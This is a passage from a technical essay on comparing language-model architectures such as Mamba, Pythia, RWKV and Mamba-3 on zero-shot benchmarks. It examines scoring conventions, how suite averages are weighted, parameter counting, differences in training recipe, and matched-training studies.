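Papers combine these rules in different ways. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues divided by the number of tokens on most tests and used the unconditional rule on ARC. Gu and Dao use raw accuracy on PIQA, ARC-Easy and WinoGrande, but divide by length on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge because normalised accuracy is higher for almost all models on those two. They chose the rule after seeing the scores, but they applied it to every model in the table, so it gives Mamba no obvious advantage. Zhang and colleagues also normalise PIQA and ARC-Easy in *KDA+*. The *OLMES* standard uses the unconditional rule for ARC-Challenge and per-byte scoring for ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and PIQA.

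The results of Gu and colleagues give an idea of what the difference between the Mamba and *KDA+* conventions is worth. For Pythia-1B, normalising PIQA and ARC-Easy lowers one score by 1.4 points and raises the other by 1.5, which leaves a six-test average almost unchanged. For Falcon-7B, both scores rise, and the average would go up by 0.7. That is slightly more than the 0.62 points by which KDA+ leads GDN-2. Zhang and colleagues scored both of those models in the same way, so their own comparison is safe from this effect. The danger arises when someone copies a baseline's scores from another paper. (With no worked examples in the prompt the effect could be larger or go the other way, as Gu and Dao's reason for leaving these two tests alone suggests.)

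Gu and colleagues collected published ARC-Challenge scores to show how much they differ. For Llama 2 7B, four papers report zero-shot scores between 43.2% and 48.5%. Combining scores from different papers can also reverse a ranking. Every source in the collection that lists both Llama 2 7B and Falcon-7B puts Llama 2 ahead, by between 1.0 and 5.2 points. But comparing Falcon's 47.5% from the OLMo paper with Llama 2's 45.9% from Meta's own paper puts Falcon ahead by 1.6 points.

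The same thing can happen with the models in this suite. Gu and Dao give Pythia-1.4B 60.5% on ARC-Easy, while *Arkios* cites a published score of 57% for a model of that name. The difference may come from normalisation, or from the version of the model or the software. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* similarly reports that separate programs for running MMLU, a large exam-style test, gave widely different scores and even ranked the models differently.

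Once researchers fix the format and the scoring rule, the remaining details matter less. Gu and colleagues slightly changed the punctuation and wording of their prompts, swapped some of the worked examples, or did both. Pythia-1B's ARC-Easy score stayed between 62.7% and 63.4%, and its PIQA score between 68.9% and 69.3%. Rounding differences between types of graphics chip can also flip an answer when two options are nearly tied. These effects are small, but a few tenths of a point on each test is not negligible beside a lead of 0.62. Biderman and colleagues ask researchers to publish their evaluation code, or at least their full prompts and scoring settings. A paper helps later comparisons most by running every model in its table through the same version of the same software.

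### What the average weighs

The suite average is the sum of the six accuracies divided by six, which is not the same as the percentage of all questions answered correctly. The chance levels of the six tests (0, 25, 50, 25, 25 and 50) add up to 175, so guessing gives an average of about 29 rather than zero. Pythia-160M's average of 40.6 is only 11.5 points above guessing, so Mamba-130M's 4.1-point lead over it is larger than it looks.

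Each test counts for a sixth of the average, however many questions it has. One more right answer on ARC-Challenge, which has 1,172 questions, raises the average by 0.014 points. One more on HellaSwag raises it by 0.0017, so an ARC-Challenge question counts for almost nine times as much. Pooling all 21,848 questions would weight every question equally, but it would give HellaSwag 46% of the weight and ARC-Challenge 5%. Pooling also increases Mamba-130M's lead from 4.1 points to 5.8.

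Researchers have not agreed on how to weight these averages. For MMLU, which has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, Biderman and colleagues say that the correct score is the average over questions, while Gu and colleagues average over subjects because they think this better represents the test's variety. For a suite of separate tests, equal weights are at least easy to understand, and they keep HellaSwag from dominating the average because of its size.

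Even with equal weights, a test on which models' scores differ widely affects the average more than one on which they are close. Across the 24 models in Gu and Dao's table, which range from 130 million to 7.4 billion parameters, scores span 43 points on LAMBADA and 37 on HellaSwag, but only 13 to 15 points on ARC-Challenge, PIQA and WinoGrande. Mamba-130M leads Pythia-160M by 11.3 points on LAMBADA. Its average lead is 4.1 points across all six tests and 2.6 points when LAMBADA is left out.

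### Two averages that do not match their columns

An average is easy to check when a paper prints every column. In Gu and Dao's table, 22 of the 24 averages agree with the six scores beside them. The other two are both for Mamba models:

| Model | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | WinoGrande | Printed average | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-370M | 55.6 | 46.5 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 28.0 | 55.3 | 50.0 | 51.7 |
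| Mamba-790M | 62.7 | 55.1 | 72.1 | 61.2 | 29.5 | 56.1 | 57.1 | 56.1 |

These are probably copying errors, unless the mistake is in one of the columns. One understates Mamba and the other overstates it, so they don't favour the new design overall, but they do distort how its lead changes with size. In the printed averages, Mamba leads the nearest Pythia model by 1.8 points at 370 million parameters and 5.2 at 790 million, which might suggest that the design helps more as models grow. In the recomputed averages, the leads are 3.4 and 4.2 points, close to the 4.1 to 4.5 at the other sizes. The recomputed average also puts Mamba-370M within 0.3 points of Pythia-1B, closer than the printed average does.

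Errors of 1.0 and 1.7 points are as large as many of the gaps that papers report as findings. Anyone who copies only the average column into a new table will also copy these errors.

### Other ways to combine the tests

The simplest alternative is to rescale each test so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. For an accuracy *s* and a chance level *c*, the rescaled score is

100 × (s − c) / (100 − c).

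After rescaling, Pythia-160M averages 14.9 and Mamba-130M averages 20.1. LAMBADA's share of the difference falls from 46% to 36%, because rescaling leaves its scores unchanged but widens the gaps on every other test. But the gaps widen most on the two-option tests. A point of accuracy on PIQA or WinoGrande becomes two rescaled points, and so does a point of random error. WinoGrande therefore gets twice the weight of LAMBADA, even though it provides almost no information about models of this size. Rescaling sets chance performance to zero, but it doesn't give more weight to the more informative tests.

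The choice of tests can matter more than the formula. *KDA+* compares five hybrid models, which combine layers that have a fixed-size memory with ordinary attention layers. The table below shows averages for four of them, recomputed from the published scores. It omits the fifth, β-Guard, which comes last on every row. KDA is the older design that KDA+ extends, and D-Clip is a modified GDN-2 that forgets faster to keep its memory stable.

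| Average | GDN-2 | D-Clip | KDA | KDA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine tests | 49.9 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 50.5 |
| Nine tests without BoolQ | 49.0 | 49.8 | 49.7 | 49.4 |
| The usual six tests | 52.7 | 53.7 | 53.8 | 53.1 |
| The usual six, rescaled above chance | 31.4 | 32.9 | 32.8 | 31.6 |

KDA+ has the highest average only when BoolQ is included. On the usual six tests it trails both KDA and D-Clip by more than half a point. It stays ahead of GDN-2 in every row, but the lead shrinks from 0.62 to 0.46 on the six tests and to 0.16 after rescaling, mainly because GDN-2 scores 2.9 points higher on WinoGrande. Zhang and colleagues inherited their list of tests, so they did not choose it to favour their own model. Still, a ranking that changes when one test is removed is weak evidence that one design is better than another.

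Another option is to divide each test's scores by their spread among the models in the table, which gives every test a similar influence. But adding or removing a weak baseline then changes the gap between two other models. This method also magnifies small differences on tests where all the models score about the same, and those differences may be mostly noise.

Counting the tests each model wins avoids combining scores from different scales, but it ignores the size of each lead. KDA+ beats GDN-2 on seven of the nine tests, which sounds more convincing than an average lead of 0.62 points, but three of those wins are by less than a quarter of a point. The count gives a lead of 0.10 points on SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, the same weight as a lead of 2.48 points on ARC-Easy.

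## Comparisons of separately released models

Researchers can compare language-model designs with the least compute by running their new model and other teams' published models through the same tests, since they then have to train only their own. A good example is the zero-shot table in Gu and Dao's 2023 paper introducing Mamba. The table is now dated, but most of the models in it have public training details, so readers can check how well matched they were.

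### The Mamba table

Gu and Dao compared Mamba with five families of released models. Pythia, OPT and GPT-Neo are Transformers. RWKV-4 keeps a fixed-size memory, as Mamba does, and Hybrid H3 combines such a memory with attention. These are the scores at about 1.4 billion parameters:

| Test | GPT-Neo 1.3B | Hybrid H3-1.3B | OPT-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RWKV-1.5B | Mamba-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
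| LAMBADA | 57.2 | 49.6 | 58.0 | 61.7 | 56.4 | 64.9 |
| HellaSwag | 48.9 | 52.6 | 53.7 | 52.1 | 52.5 | 59.1 |
| PIQA | 71.1 | 71.3 | 72.4 | 71.0 | 72.4 | 74.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 56.2 | 59.2 | 56.7 | 60.5 | 60.5 | 65.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25.9 | 28.1 | 29.6 | 28.5 | 29.4 | 32.8 |
| WinoGrande | 54.9 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 57.2 | 54.6 | 61.5 |
| Average | 52.4 | 53.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 | 54.3 | 59.7 |

And these are the scores at about 2.8 billion:

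| Test | GPT-Neo 2.7B | Hybrid H3-2.7B | OPT-2.7B | Pythia-2.8B | RWKV-3B | Mamba-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 62.2 | 55.7 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 63.9 | 69.2 |
| HellaSwag | 55.8 | 59.7 | 60.6 | 59.3 | 59.6 | 66.1 |
| PIQA | 72.1 | 73.3 | 74.8 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 75.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 61.1 | 65.6 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 67.8 | 69.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 30.2 | 32.3 | 31.3 | 32.9 | 33.1 | 36.3 |
| WinoGrande | 57.6 | 61.4 | 61.0 | 59.7 | 59.6 | 63.5 |
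| Average | 56.5 | 58.0 | 58.7 | 59.1 | 59.6 | 63.3 |

"Mamba: Linear-Time Sequence Modeling with Selective State Spaces" concluded that Mamba was the best model of its size on every test. This is correct except for a tie with Pythia on WinoGrande at the smallest size. At 2.8 billion parameters, Mamba's average score is 4.2 points above Pythia's and 3.7 above RWKV's.

They also concluded that Mamba generally matched models twice as large. Mamba-1.4B averages slightly higher than all five baselines in the second table. Mamba-2.8B averages 63.3, higher than the four models they tested with 6 to 7.4 billion parameters, which range from 61.7 for Pythia-6.9B to 63.0 for GPT-J-6B, another EleutherAI Transformer. However, GPT-J scores higher than Mamba-2.8B on four of the six tests, and its average is lower because Mamba-2.8B does better on ARC-Easy and LAMBADA.

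Scores also differ a good deal among the Transformers. Biderman and colleagues list GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B as equivalents of Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B, with the same architecture and the same number of non-embedding parameters. EleutherAI trained both families on the Pile, yet Pythia averages 2.8 points more than GPT-Neo at the smaller size and 2.6 more at the larger. The tokenizer, training settings and other details can therefore separate models of nearly the same design by more than half of Mamba's lead over Pythia.

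### What Mamba, Pythia and RWKV have in common

Gu and Dao treated Pythia and RWKV as the most important baselines because they share Mamba's training text (the Pile), tokenizer (made by EleutherAI for GPT-NeoX), and training length (about 300 billion tokens). Most tables of released models compare models that are much less closely matched. The shared training text rules out better text as the reason for Mamba's lead, and if any test questions appear in the Pile, all three families could have learned from them. The match also makes perplexity comparable. On held-out text from the Pile, perplexity is 6.22 for Mamba-2.8B, 6.73 for Pythia-2.8B, and 7.00 for RWKV-3B.

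The other baselines are less well matched. Meta has not released OPT's training text. GPT-Neo and Hybrid H3 use the GPT-2 tokenizer. Gu and Dao describe all the baselines as trained on up to 300 billion tokens, but *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), the paper that introduced H3, gives 400 billion for the hybrid models. The extra text should have helped Hybrid H3, so Mamba's lead over it is, if anything, more impressive than it looks. Much of that lead is on LAMBADA, where Mamba scores 13.5 points more than Hybrid H3-2.7B. The tokenizer can't be the main reason, because GPT-Neo 2.7B uses the same one and scores 6.5 points more than Hybrid H3 there.

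RWKV's training length also only roughly matches Pythia's. *RWKV* (Peng, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) reports one full pass over the Pile, or 330 billion tokens, whereas Pythia's training stopped at 300 billion. By the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, 10% more text lowers the loss by about 0.9%. This small advantage favors RWKV, so it cannot explain Mamba's lead.

RWKV has a disadvantage in context length, the amount of text a model processes at once during training. Its developers trained it on stretches of 1,024 tokens, while Pythia and Mamba trained on 2,048. When Peng and colleagues later trained RWKV further on longer stretches, its loss on the Pile fell as the context grew. A short training context probably harms perplexity more than scores on the six tests, whose questions are short. The larger models fit this explanation, since RWKV-3B has a worse perplexity than Pythia-2.8B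 but a slightly better test average, but at the smaller size RWKV is behind on both.

Peng and colleagues had similarly compared RWKV with Pythia, OPT and BLOOM, a multilingual family of Transformers, on twelve tests a few months before Mamba appeared. They concluded that RWKV performed about as well as Transformers of similar size. They left out models trained on far more text, which would have scored higher for reasons unrelated to design. Models with the same parameter count and amount of text also take roughly the same amount of computation to train, which for these models is about six operations per parameter per training token.

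### Counting parameters with and without embeddings

Gu and Dao's table pairs Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, Mamba-370M with Pythia-410M, and Mamba-790M with Pythia-1B. The Mamba model has the smaller parameter count in its name in all three pairs, but in the two smallest pairs the difference comes from the embedding parameters.

Pythia has separate embedding tables for input and output, while Mamba uses a single table for both. In Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, each table has 768 parameters per vocabulary entry.

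*Revenge of the Fallen?* (Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen, 2024) counted all the parameters in the released models. Pythia-160M has 162.3 million. Its two embedding tables have 50,304 rows each and take up 2 × 50,304 × 768 = 77.3 million, leaving 85.1 million for the rest of the network. Mamba-130M has 129.1 million. Its one embedding table has 50,280 rows and takes up 38.6 million, leaving 90.5 million. Pythia-160M is therefore 26% larger than Mamba-130M with the embeddings and 6% smaller without them.

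Mamba-130M has more parameters than Pythia-160M, not counting embeddings, because of its memory mechanism. Each Mamba block has three large matrices with about 6*D*² parameters in total, where *D* is the model's width (768 here), so two blocks have about 12*D*², the same as one standard Transformer layer. Mamba-130M has 24 blocks, so these matrices contain 24 × 6 × 768² = 84.9 million parameters, almost exactly the size of Pythia-160M without its embeddings. The memory mechanism and other small parts add 5.6 million.

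The same subtraction works for the other pairs. All figures are in millions.

| Pair | Pythia, total | Mamba, total | Pythia, no embeddings | Mamba, no embeddings | Mamba relative to Pythia, no embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M | 162.3 | 129.1 | 85.1 | 90.5 | +6% |
| Pythia-410M and Mamba-370M | 405.3 | 371.5 | 302.3 | 320.0 | +6% |
| Pythia-1B and Mamba-790M | 1,011.8 | 793.2 | 805.7 | 716.0 | −11% |
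| Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B | 1,414.6 | 1,372.2 | 1,208.6 | 1,269.2 | +5% |
| Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B | 2,775.2 | 2,768.3 | 2,517.7 | 2,639.6 | +5% |

The sizes in the models' names also depend on which parameters are counted. Until January 2023, EleutherAI called its models Pythia-125M, 350M, 800M, 1.3B and 2.7B. It then renamed them so that the parameter counts included both embedding tables. Under the old names, Mamba-130M would have looked slightly larger than the Pythia model it is paired with. Biderman and colleagues chose the new names because they reflect how much memory a model needs, but for most analyses they recommend counting only the parameters outside the embeddings.

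Neither way of counting parameters explains much of the score gap. In Gu and Dao's table, Pythia-2.8B averages 3.9 points more than Pythia-1.4B. At that rate, 5% more parameters would add about a quarter of a point, but Mamba leads by more than 4. At the middle size, Mamba-790M is smaller than Pythia-1B by either count, yet its average, corrected for a misprint, is 4.2 points higher.

### Differences in training recipe

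The models differ much more in how their developers trained them. Training consists of many small updates to the parameters. The batch size is the amount of text the model processes for each update, and the learning rate controls how far an update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise the learning rate at the start of training to a peak and then lower it. For the models with about 1.4 billion parameters, the published settings are as follows:

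| Setting | Pythia-1.4B | RWKV-1.5B | Mamba-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 330 billion | 300 billion |
| Context length, in tokens | 2,048 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Batch size, in tokens | 2.1 million | 0.13 or 0.26 million | 1 million |
| Number of updates | 143,000 | more than 1.2 million | about 300,000 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| Final learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

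Pythia uses the same peak learning rate at this size as OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Gu and Dao multiplied GPT-3's peak learning rates by five, following newer models such as Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA. They also adopted other changes from those models, including a simpler way to keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range.

Biderman and colleagues designed Pythia to study how models change with size and over the course of training, not to be as strong as possible. They therefore kept the settings consistent across all eight models, even where they expected this to hurt the smaller ones. All eight used the same large batch size, which was four to eight times the usual size for models with under a billion parameters. They also ran the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in parallel, which earlier researchers had advised against for models below 6 billion parameters.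 To their surprise, Pythia still performed about as well as OPT, and Gu and Dao's table shows the same. Pythia fairly represented the Transformers that researchers could download in early 2023, but by the end of that year they could train stronger ones.

Gu and Dao provide some evidence of how much the recipe matters. They trained Hyena, another attention-free design, once with GPT-3's recipe and once with the newer one. They describe the improvement in loss as large, but show it only on a graph, without giving a number. The experiment covered models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on at most 26 billion tokens. It does not show how many points the newer recipe would have added to Pythia's scores on the six tests after 300 billion tokens.

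A later paper, *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), comes much closer to an answer. In it, the same two researchers introduced Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, and trained a 2.7-billion-parameter Transformer, which they call Transformer++, on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. Transformer++ uses Pythia's tokenizer but the newer recipe and several newer components, including a different feed-forward layer. Its mean on the six tests, recomputed from the published scores, is 63.6, nearly four and a half points above Pythia-2.8B and slightly above Mamba-2.8B. Mamba scores 2 points higher on ARC-Easy, while Transformer++ scores 1.1 points higher on LAMBADA and 1.5 higher on ARC-Challenge.

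The newer recipe and components could therefore account for the whole four-point lead, even if Mamba's memory mechanism added nothing. Transformer++ also beats Pythia-6.9B, by 1.8 points. By Gu and Dao's reasoning about Mamba, this would show that a Transformer can match Transformers twice its size. The result does not separate the learning rate from the other changes, so the recipe's own contribution remains unknown.

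Gu and Dao had already found in 2023 that Mamba reached about the same loss as a Transformer++ at sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters. They reasonably presented this as a success, because earlier attention-free models had fallen short of a well-trained Transformer. But they left Transformer++ out of their zero-shot table and wrote in their abstract that Mamba outperforms Transformers of the same size. A reader who saw only the abstract and the table would expect a larger advantage than the loss experiments support.

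Each design should arguably have its own training recipe. Some designs may tolerate high learning rates better than others, and if so, part of the gain from a higher rate should be credited to the design. Gu and Dao saw something like this in very small models trained on DNA sequences. The best learning rate for the Transformer was 0.002, while Mamba did best at 0.008, the highest rate they tried. Mamba also did better than the Transformer when both used 0.002. But to apply this argument to the zero-shot table, they would also have had to search for Pythia's best learning rate, which would have meant retraining Pythia.

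### The odd perplexity of Pythia-160M

In Gu and Dao's table, the Pile perplexity of 29.64 for the Pythia-160M baseline looks wrong. Mamba-130M has a perplexity of 10.56 and Pythia-410M has 9.95, and perplexity falls smoothly from 7.82 to 6.51 across the larger Pythia models. Extending that curve down to Pythia-160M would give roughly 13.

A misprint is unlikely, because the model's perplexity on LAMBADA is also high, at 38.10, compared with 16.07 for Mamba-130M. Gu and Dao also don't seem to have tested a damaged copy, since the LAMBADA accuracy they report, 33.0%, is close to the 32.8% that Biderman and colleagues had measured.

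The two smallest Pythia models apparently got worse late in training. Biderman and colleagues published scores for a checkpoint taken after 93,000 of the 143,000 updates. At that point, Pythia-160M answered 36.8% of LAMBADA correctly, 4 points more than at the end. Pythia-70M fell from 21.4% to 18.5% over the same period, while every larger model improved. The same thing happened in a second set of Pythia models, trained on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents.

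A model that becomes overconfident in its wrong guesses can have a much worse perplexity while its accuracy falls only a little. This could explain why accuracy fell by only 4 points when perplexity was more than twice the expected value, but neither paper gives a cause, and the perplexity may have been measured incorrectly.

Whatever the cause of its late drop on LAMBADA, Pythia-160M is a poor baseline for Mamba-130M, the smallest Mamba. The drop alone accounts for 0.7 points of Mamba-130M's 4.1-point lead in the six-test average. OPT-125M would have been a stronger baseline on LAMBADA, where Biderman and colleagues measured it at 37.9%, but Gu and Dao did not include OPT at this size. Mamba-130M would still have led it by more than 6 points.

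### What a gap between released models can support

Comparing released models is a good way to choose which one to use. Someone choosing among these models in 2023, who cared about abilities like those measured by the six tests, had good reason to prefer Mamba-2.8B to Pythia-2.8B, whether the advantage came from the memory mechanism or the learning rate.

Mamba's score is also informative without any baseline, so it doesn't matter here whether training recipes match. It shows that a model with a fixed-size memory can reach 63.3 on this suite after training on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, which was a new result in 2023.

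The comparison cannot show why one model scores higher, because each released model combines a design with a recipe that its developers chose for their own reasons. Running more tests on the same models does not help, since every test compares the same combinations. Testing several sizes of each model doesn't help much either, because the recipes can differ at every size. Mamba leads Pythia by 3.4 to 4.5 points at all five sizes, and the two teams used different recipes at all five.

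Researchers still use these models to draw conclusions about design. Michaelov and colleagues tested how well Pythia, RWKV and Mamba predict people's reading times and the N400, a brain response that is weaker when a word is more predictable. They wrote that they could measure the effect of architecture because the models were similar in size and trained on the same text. Mamba and RWKV mostly predicted the N400 better than Pythia. The researchers also compared models with similar perplexities, which removes some of the effect of a better training recipe. Even so, the result may reflect these particular models as much as a general difference between recurrent networks and Transformers.

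Including more than one model of each design can show when a difference comes from the particular models rather than the design. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, chose models trained on the Pile "for a fair comparison". They measured how smoothly a model's internal numbers change from layer to layer, with lower values meaning smoother change. On inputs of about 2,000 tokens, the two Transformers scored 0.28 (Pythia-2.8B) and 0.98 (GPT-Neo 2.7B), while the two state-space models scored 0.19 (Mamba-2.8B) and 1.93 (Mamba-2 at 2.7 billion parameters). Comparing only Pythia with Mamba-2 would have made Transformers look much smoother, and comparing only GPT-Neo with the first Mamba would have suggested the opposite. Using all four models, they concluded that smoothness depends more on the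 particular model than on the type of architecture.

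## Comparisons in which one team trains every model

A team that trains every model in its table can give them all the same text, tokenizer, number of tokens and code. Score gaps then can't come from an outdated training recipe for the baseline, as much of Mamba's lead over Pythia may. The models still differ in some ways besides their design, and two models with the same average score can have very different abilities.

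### The usual academic setting

University-scale experiments typically use models of about 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of text. The text usually comes from FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages filtered for educational content, or SlimPajama, a cleaned mixture of web pages, books, code and other sources. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) uses this setup and calls it the standard academic setting, citing as examples the papers on Gated DeltaNet (GDN) and Titans, two model designs with a built-in memory.

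Allen-Zhu trains every design on the same passages in the same order. Each update uses 48 passages of 4,096 tokens, and the 510,000 updates total 100.2 billion tokens. That is a third as many tokens as Pythia and Mamba were trained on, but still about 75 tokens per parameter.

### How large the gaps are in matched runs

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues at NVIDIA made this kind of comparison at a much larger scale in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024). They trained a Transformer, a Mamba and a Mamba-2, each with about 8 billion parameters, on 1.1 trillion tokens. They also trained a Transformer, a Mamba-2 and a hybrid on 3.5 trillion tokens. The hybrid has 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Gu and Dao were among the co-authors. The study includes all of the usual six tests except LAMBADA.

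| Model | Tokens | WinoGrande | PIQA | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.1 trillion | 69.2 | 78.3 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 43.1 | 67.9 |
| Mamba | 1.1 trillion | 68.3 | 78.9 | 75.6 | 75.4 | 42.2 | 68.1 |
| Mamba-2 | 1.1 trillion | 70.8 | 78.4 | 75.5 | 75.1 | 43.0 | 68.6 |
| Transformer | 3.5 trillion | 69.1 | 78.6 | 75.9 | 73.3 | 43.8 | 68.1 |
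| Mamba-2 | 3.5 trillion | 71.6 | 79.8 | 77.7 | 75.9 | 48.1 | 70.6 |
| Hybrid | 3.5 trillion | 71.3 | 79.7 | 77.7 | 77.2 | 47.7 | 70.7 |

After 1.1 trillion tokens, the three designs' mean scores are within 0.7 points of each other. After 3.5 trillion, Mamba-2 leads the Transformer by 2.5 points, because Mamba-2's mean rose by 2.1 points and the Transformer's by only 0.3. The longer runs also used batches four times as large and a learning rate three times as high. With one run per design, it is hard to tell whether Mamba-2 benefits more from extra text or the new settings suited the Transformer less well.

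*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, March 2026) compares five designs at four sizes, with every model trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Two of the five designs are versions of Mamba-3. The basic version changes how Mamba-2 updates its memory. The MIMO ("multiple-input, multiple-output") version does several times more arithmetic at each update without enlarging the memory. The table gives the mean of the usual six tests, recomputed from the published scores because the paper's average includes a seventh test, OpenBookQA.

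| Design | 180 million | 440 million | 880 million | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 46.3 | 53.5 | 57.2 | 59.6 |
| GDN | 46.7 | 53.4 | 57.9 | 59.9 |
| Mamba-2 | 46.2 | 53.5 | 57.2 | 59.6 |
| Mamba-3, basic | 46.8 | 53.8 | 58.5 | 60.5 |
| Mamba-3, MIMO | 47.2 | 54.8 | 59.7 | 61.8 |

The Transformer and Mamba-2 score within a tenth of a point of each other at every size, whereas the first Mamba led the released Pythia models by about four points. Basic Mamba-3 leads the best of the three older designs by 0.1 to 0.6 points, and the MIMO version adds another 0.4 to 1.3. Both leads are small, but they appear at all four sizes. The sizes are somewhat like repeated trials, so this consistency is better evidence than the result at any one size.

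In November 2026, Rochau independently tested four of these five designs, all except GDN. Rochau trained eleven models on 2 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and continued five of them to 10 billion, using the same recipe and one random seed for all. The models have between 504.5 and 508.0 million parameters. At 10 billion tokens, the MIMO version of Mamba-3 averages 0.5 points more than the basic version on seven tests. A paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test questions, gives a 95% interval from −0.2 to +1.2. Lahoti and colleagues had found a lead of 1.2 points at 440 million parameters, with ten times as much text. The new difference is in the same direction, but its interval includes both that lead and zero.

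Rochau also wrote new code for basic Mamba-3 that does the same mathematics as the official version, and trained both for 1 billion tokens from different random starting values. Their losses were 3.2335 and 3.2367, and their seven-test averages differed by 0.2 points. But on a test of finding a fact in a long passage, the new version scored 4.0 points higher, with an interval from 2.5 to 5.5, and the difference was significant in the study's paired test. Since the two designs are the same, the cause must be the random starting values or small details of the code. The paired test shows that one trained model beats another on questions of this kind, which a reader can easily mistake for evidence about the design.

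Some of the larger differences reversed with more training. At 2 billion tokens, one of the study's own designs led basic Mamba-3 by 13.4 points on the same long-passage test, but at 10 billion tokens it trailed by 2.3 points. Both differences were statistically significant. The learning rate was constant up to 2 billion tokens and fell afterwards, so the schedule, as well as the extra text, may have contributed to the reversal.

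### One learning rate for all, or a search for each

Training every design at the same learning rate can favor some over others, because designs can differ in the rate that suits them. Waleffe and colleagues used the same settings for all their models, after smaller experiments suggested that Mamba and Transformers need similar ones. Rochau used a peak rate of 0.0015 for every language model, without tuning any of them.

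The November study trained its attention model with the Mamba recipe. At 2 billion tokens, that model's loss was 0.085 higher than that of basic Mamba-3. In the study by Lahoti and colleagues, the same two designs differed in loss by only 0.012 at 440 million parameters, with perplexities of 13.03 for attention and 12.87 for Mamba-3. The recipe may have suited attention poorly, or Transformers may learn more slowly at first and catch up later. Allen-Zhu reports that models like Mamba often have lower perplexity early in training. Rochau acknowledges that the attention model used the Mamba recipe and describes it as a reference.

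Smaller experiments in the same paper show how much the rate can matter. Rochau trained models of about 1.2 million parameters to recall stored items, with and without a set of gates that adjust what goes into memory. On the hardest version of the task, removing the gates from one design cost 0.4 points at a learning rate of 0.001. At 0.002 it cost 61 points, because the models without gates failed to learn. A paper that tried only the higher rate would have concluded that this design could not do without its gates. (In a closely related design the gates mattered at both rates, and removing them cost 22 points at the lower one and 75 at the higher.)

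Searching for a good rate for each design avoids this problem but can introduce a bias. Allen-Zhu tried two rates for Transformers and three for designs with a fixed-size memory, then reported the best score on each test. The best of three noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of two. If the rates were equally good and the scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the third attempt would raise the best score by about 0.3 points on average. The bias favours the fixed-size-memory designs, so it can't explain why they do worse on some tests.

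Even when a team trains every model with the same recipe, it has usually put more work into the new design. Lahoti and colleagues compared several versions of the Mamba-3 update at 440 million parameters and kept the ones that worked best under their recipe. They took the settings for GDN and the Transformer from earlier papers. This is normal practice, and perhaps unavoidable, but a half-point lead could reflect the extra development work.

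Software defaults can also put a baseline at a disadvantage. For about two months in 2025, a widely used public library for GDN and simpler designs of its kind set the random starting values at less than a third of their usual size. Allen-Zhu found that this hurt performance and restored the old value, as the library's authors later did. The library also scaled down some starting values by default, while the standard code for Transformers and Mamba-2 did not. Two models in the same table can therefore start training with differently scaled values without anyone intending it.

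### Reaching the same parameter count

A new memory mechanism usually has more or fewer parameters than the one it replaces, so researchers have to adjust another part of the model to reach the same total. Lahoti and colleagues kept the number of layers the same and narrowed the feed-forward layers of the MIMO models. At 1.5 billion parameters, this reduced their inner width from 4,096 to 3,824.

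Rochau changed the number of layers first and trimmed the feed-forward layers only when necessary. His MIMO model therefore has 27 layers, and his basic Mamba-3 has 29. The attention model also has 29 layers, but its feed-forward layers are 40% wider than basic Mamba-3's because attention has fewer parameters than the Mamba mechanisms. The two studies thus tested somewhat different models under the name "Mamba-3 MIMO". Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape matters much less than its size, which suggests that the effect on loss is small.

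Waleffe and colleagues matched their models less exactly. The Transformer has 8.53 billion parameters, Mamba-2 has 8.24 billion and the hybrid has 8.66 billion. Each model has two embedding tables with 256,000 rows and a width of 4,096, which together hold 2.1 billion parameters. Without them, Mamba-2 is about 5% smaller than the Transformer and the hybrid is 2% larger. Mamba-2 leads the Transformer despite being smaller, and 2% more parameters can't explain much of the hybrid's 2.6-point lead.

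### Equal compute and equal memory

Models with the same parameter count, trained on the same text, can still need different amounts of computation. In the academic setting, a layer of width *d* has about 12*d*² parameters, which take 24*d*² operations per token in a forward pass. Attention also compares each token with all the earlier ones, which adds about 2*dL* operations per token, averaged over a context of *L* tokens. With *d* = 2,048 and *L* = 4,096, attention adds 4*d*² operations, a sixth of the 24*d*² that the parameters take.

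The difference is probably larger for Mamba-3's MIMO version, which does more arithmetic by design. Lahoti and colleagues report that their code for its memory step runs about half as fast as the basic version's. Rochau timed a forward and a backward pass of the official code at 14.3 milliseconds for the MIMO version and 2.5 for the basic one, though with slightly different timing methods. The rest of the model takes the same time in both versions, so a whole training run slows down less than the memory step does.

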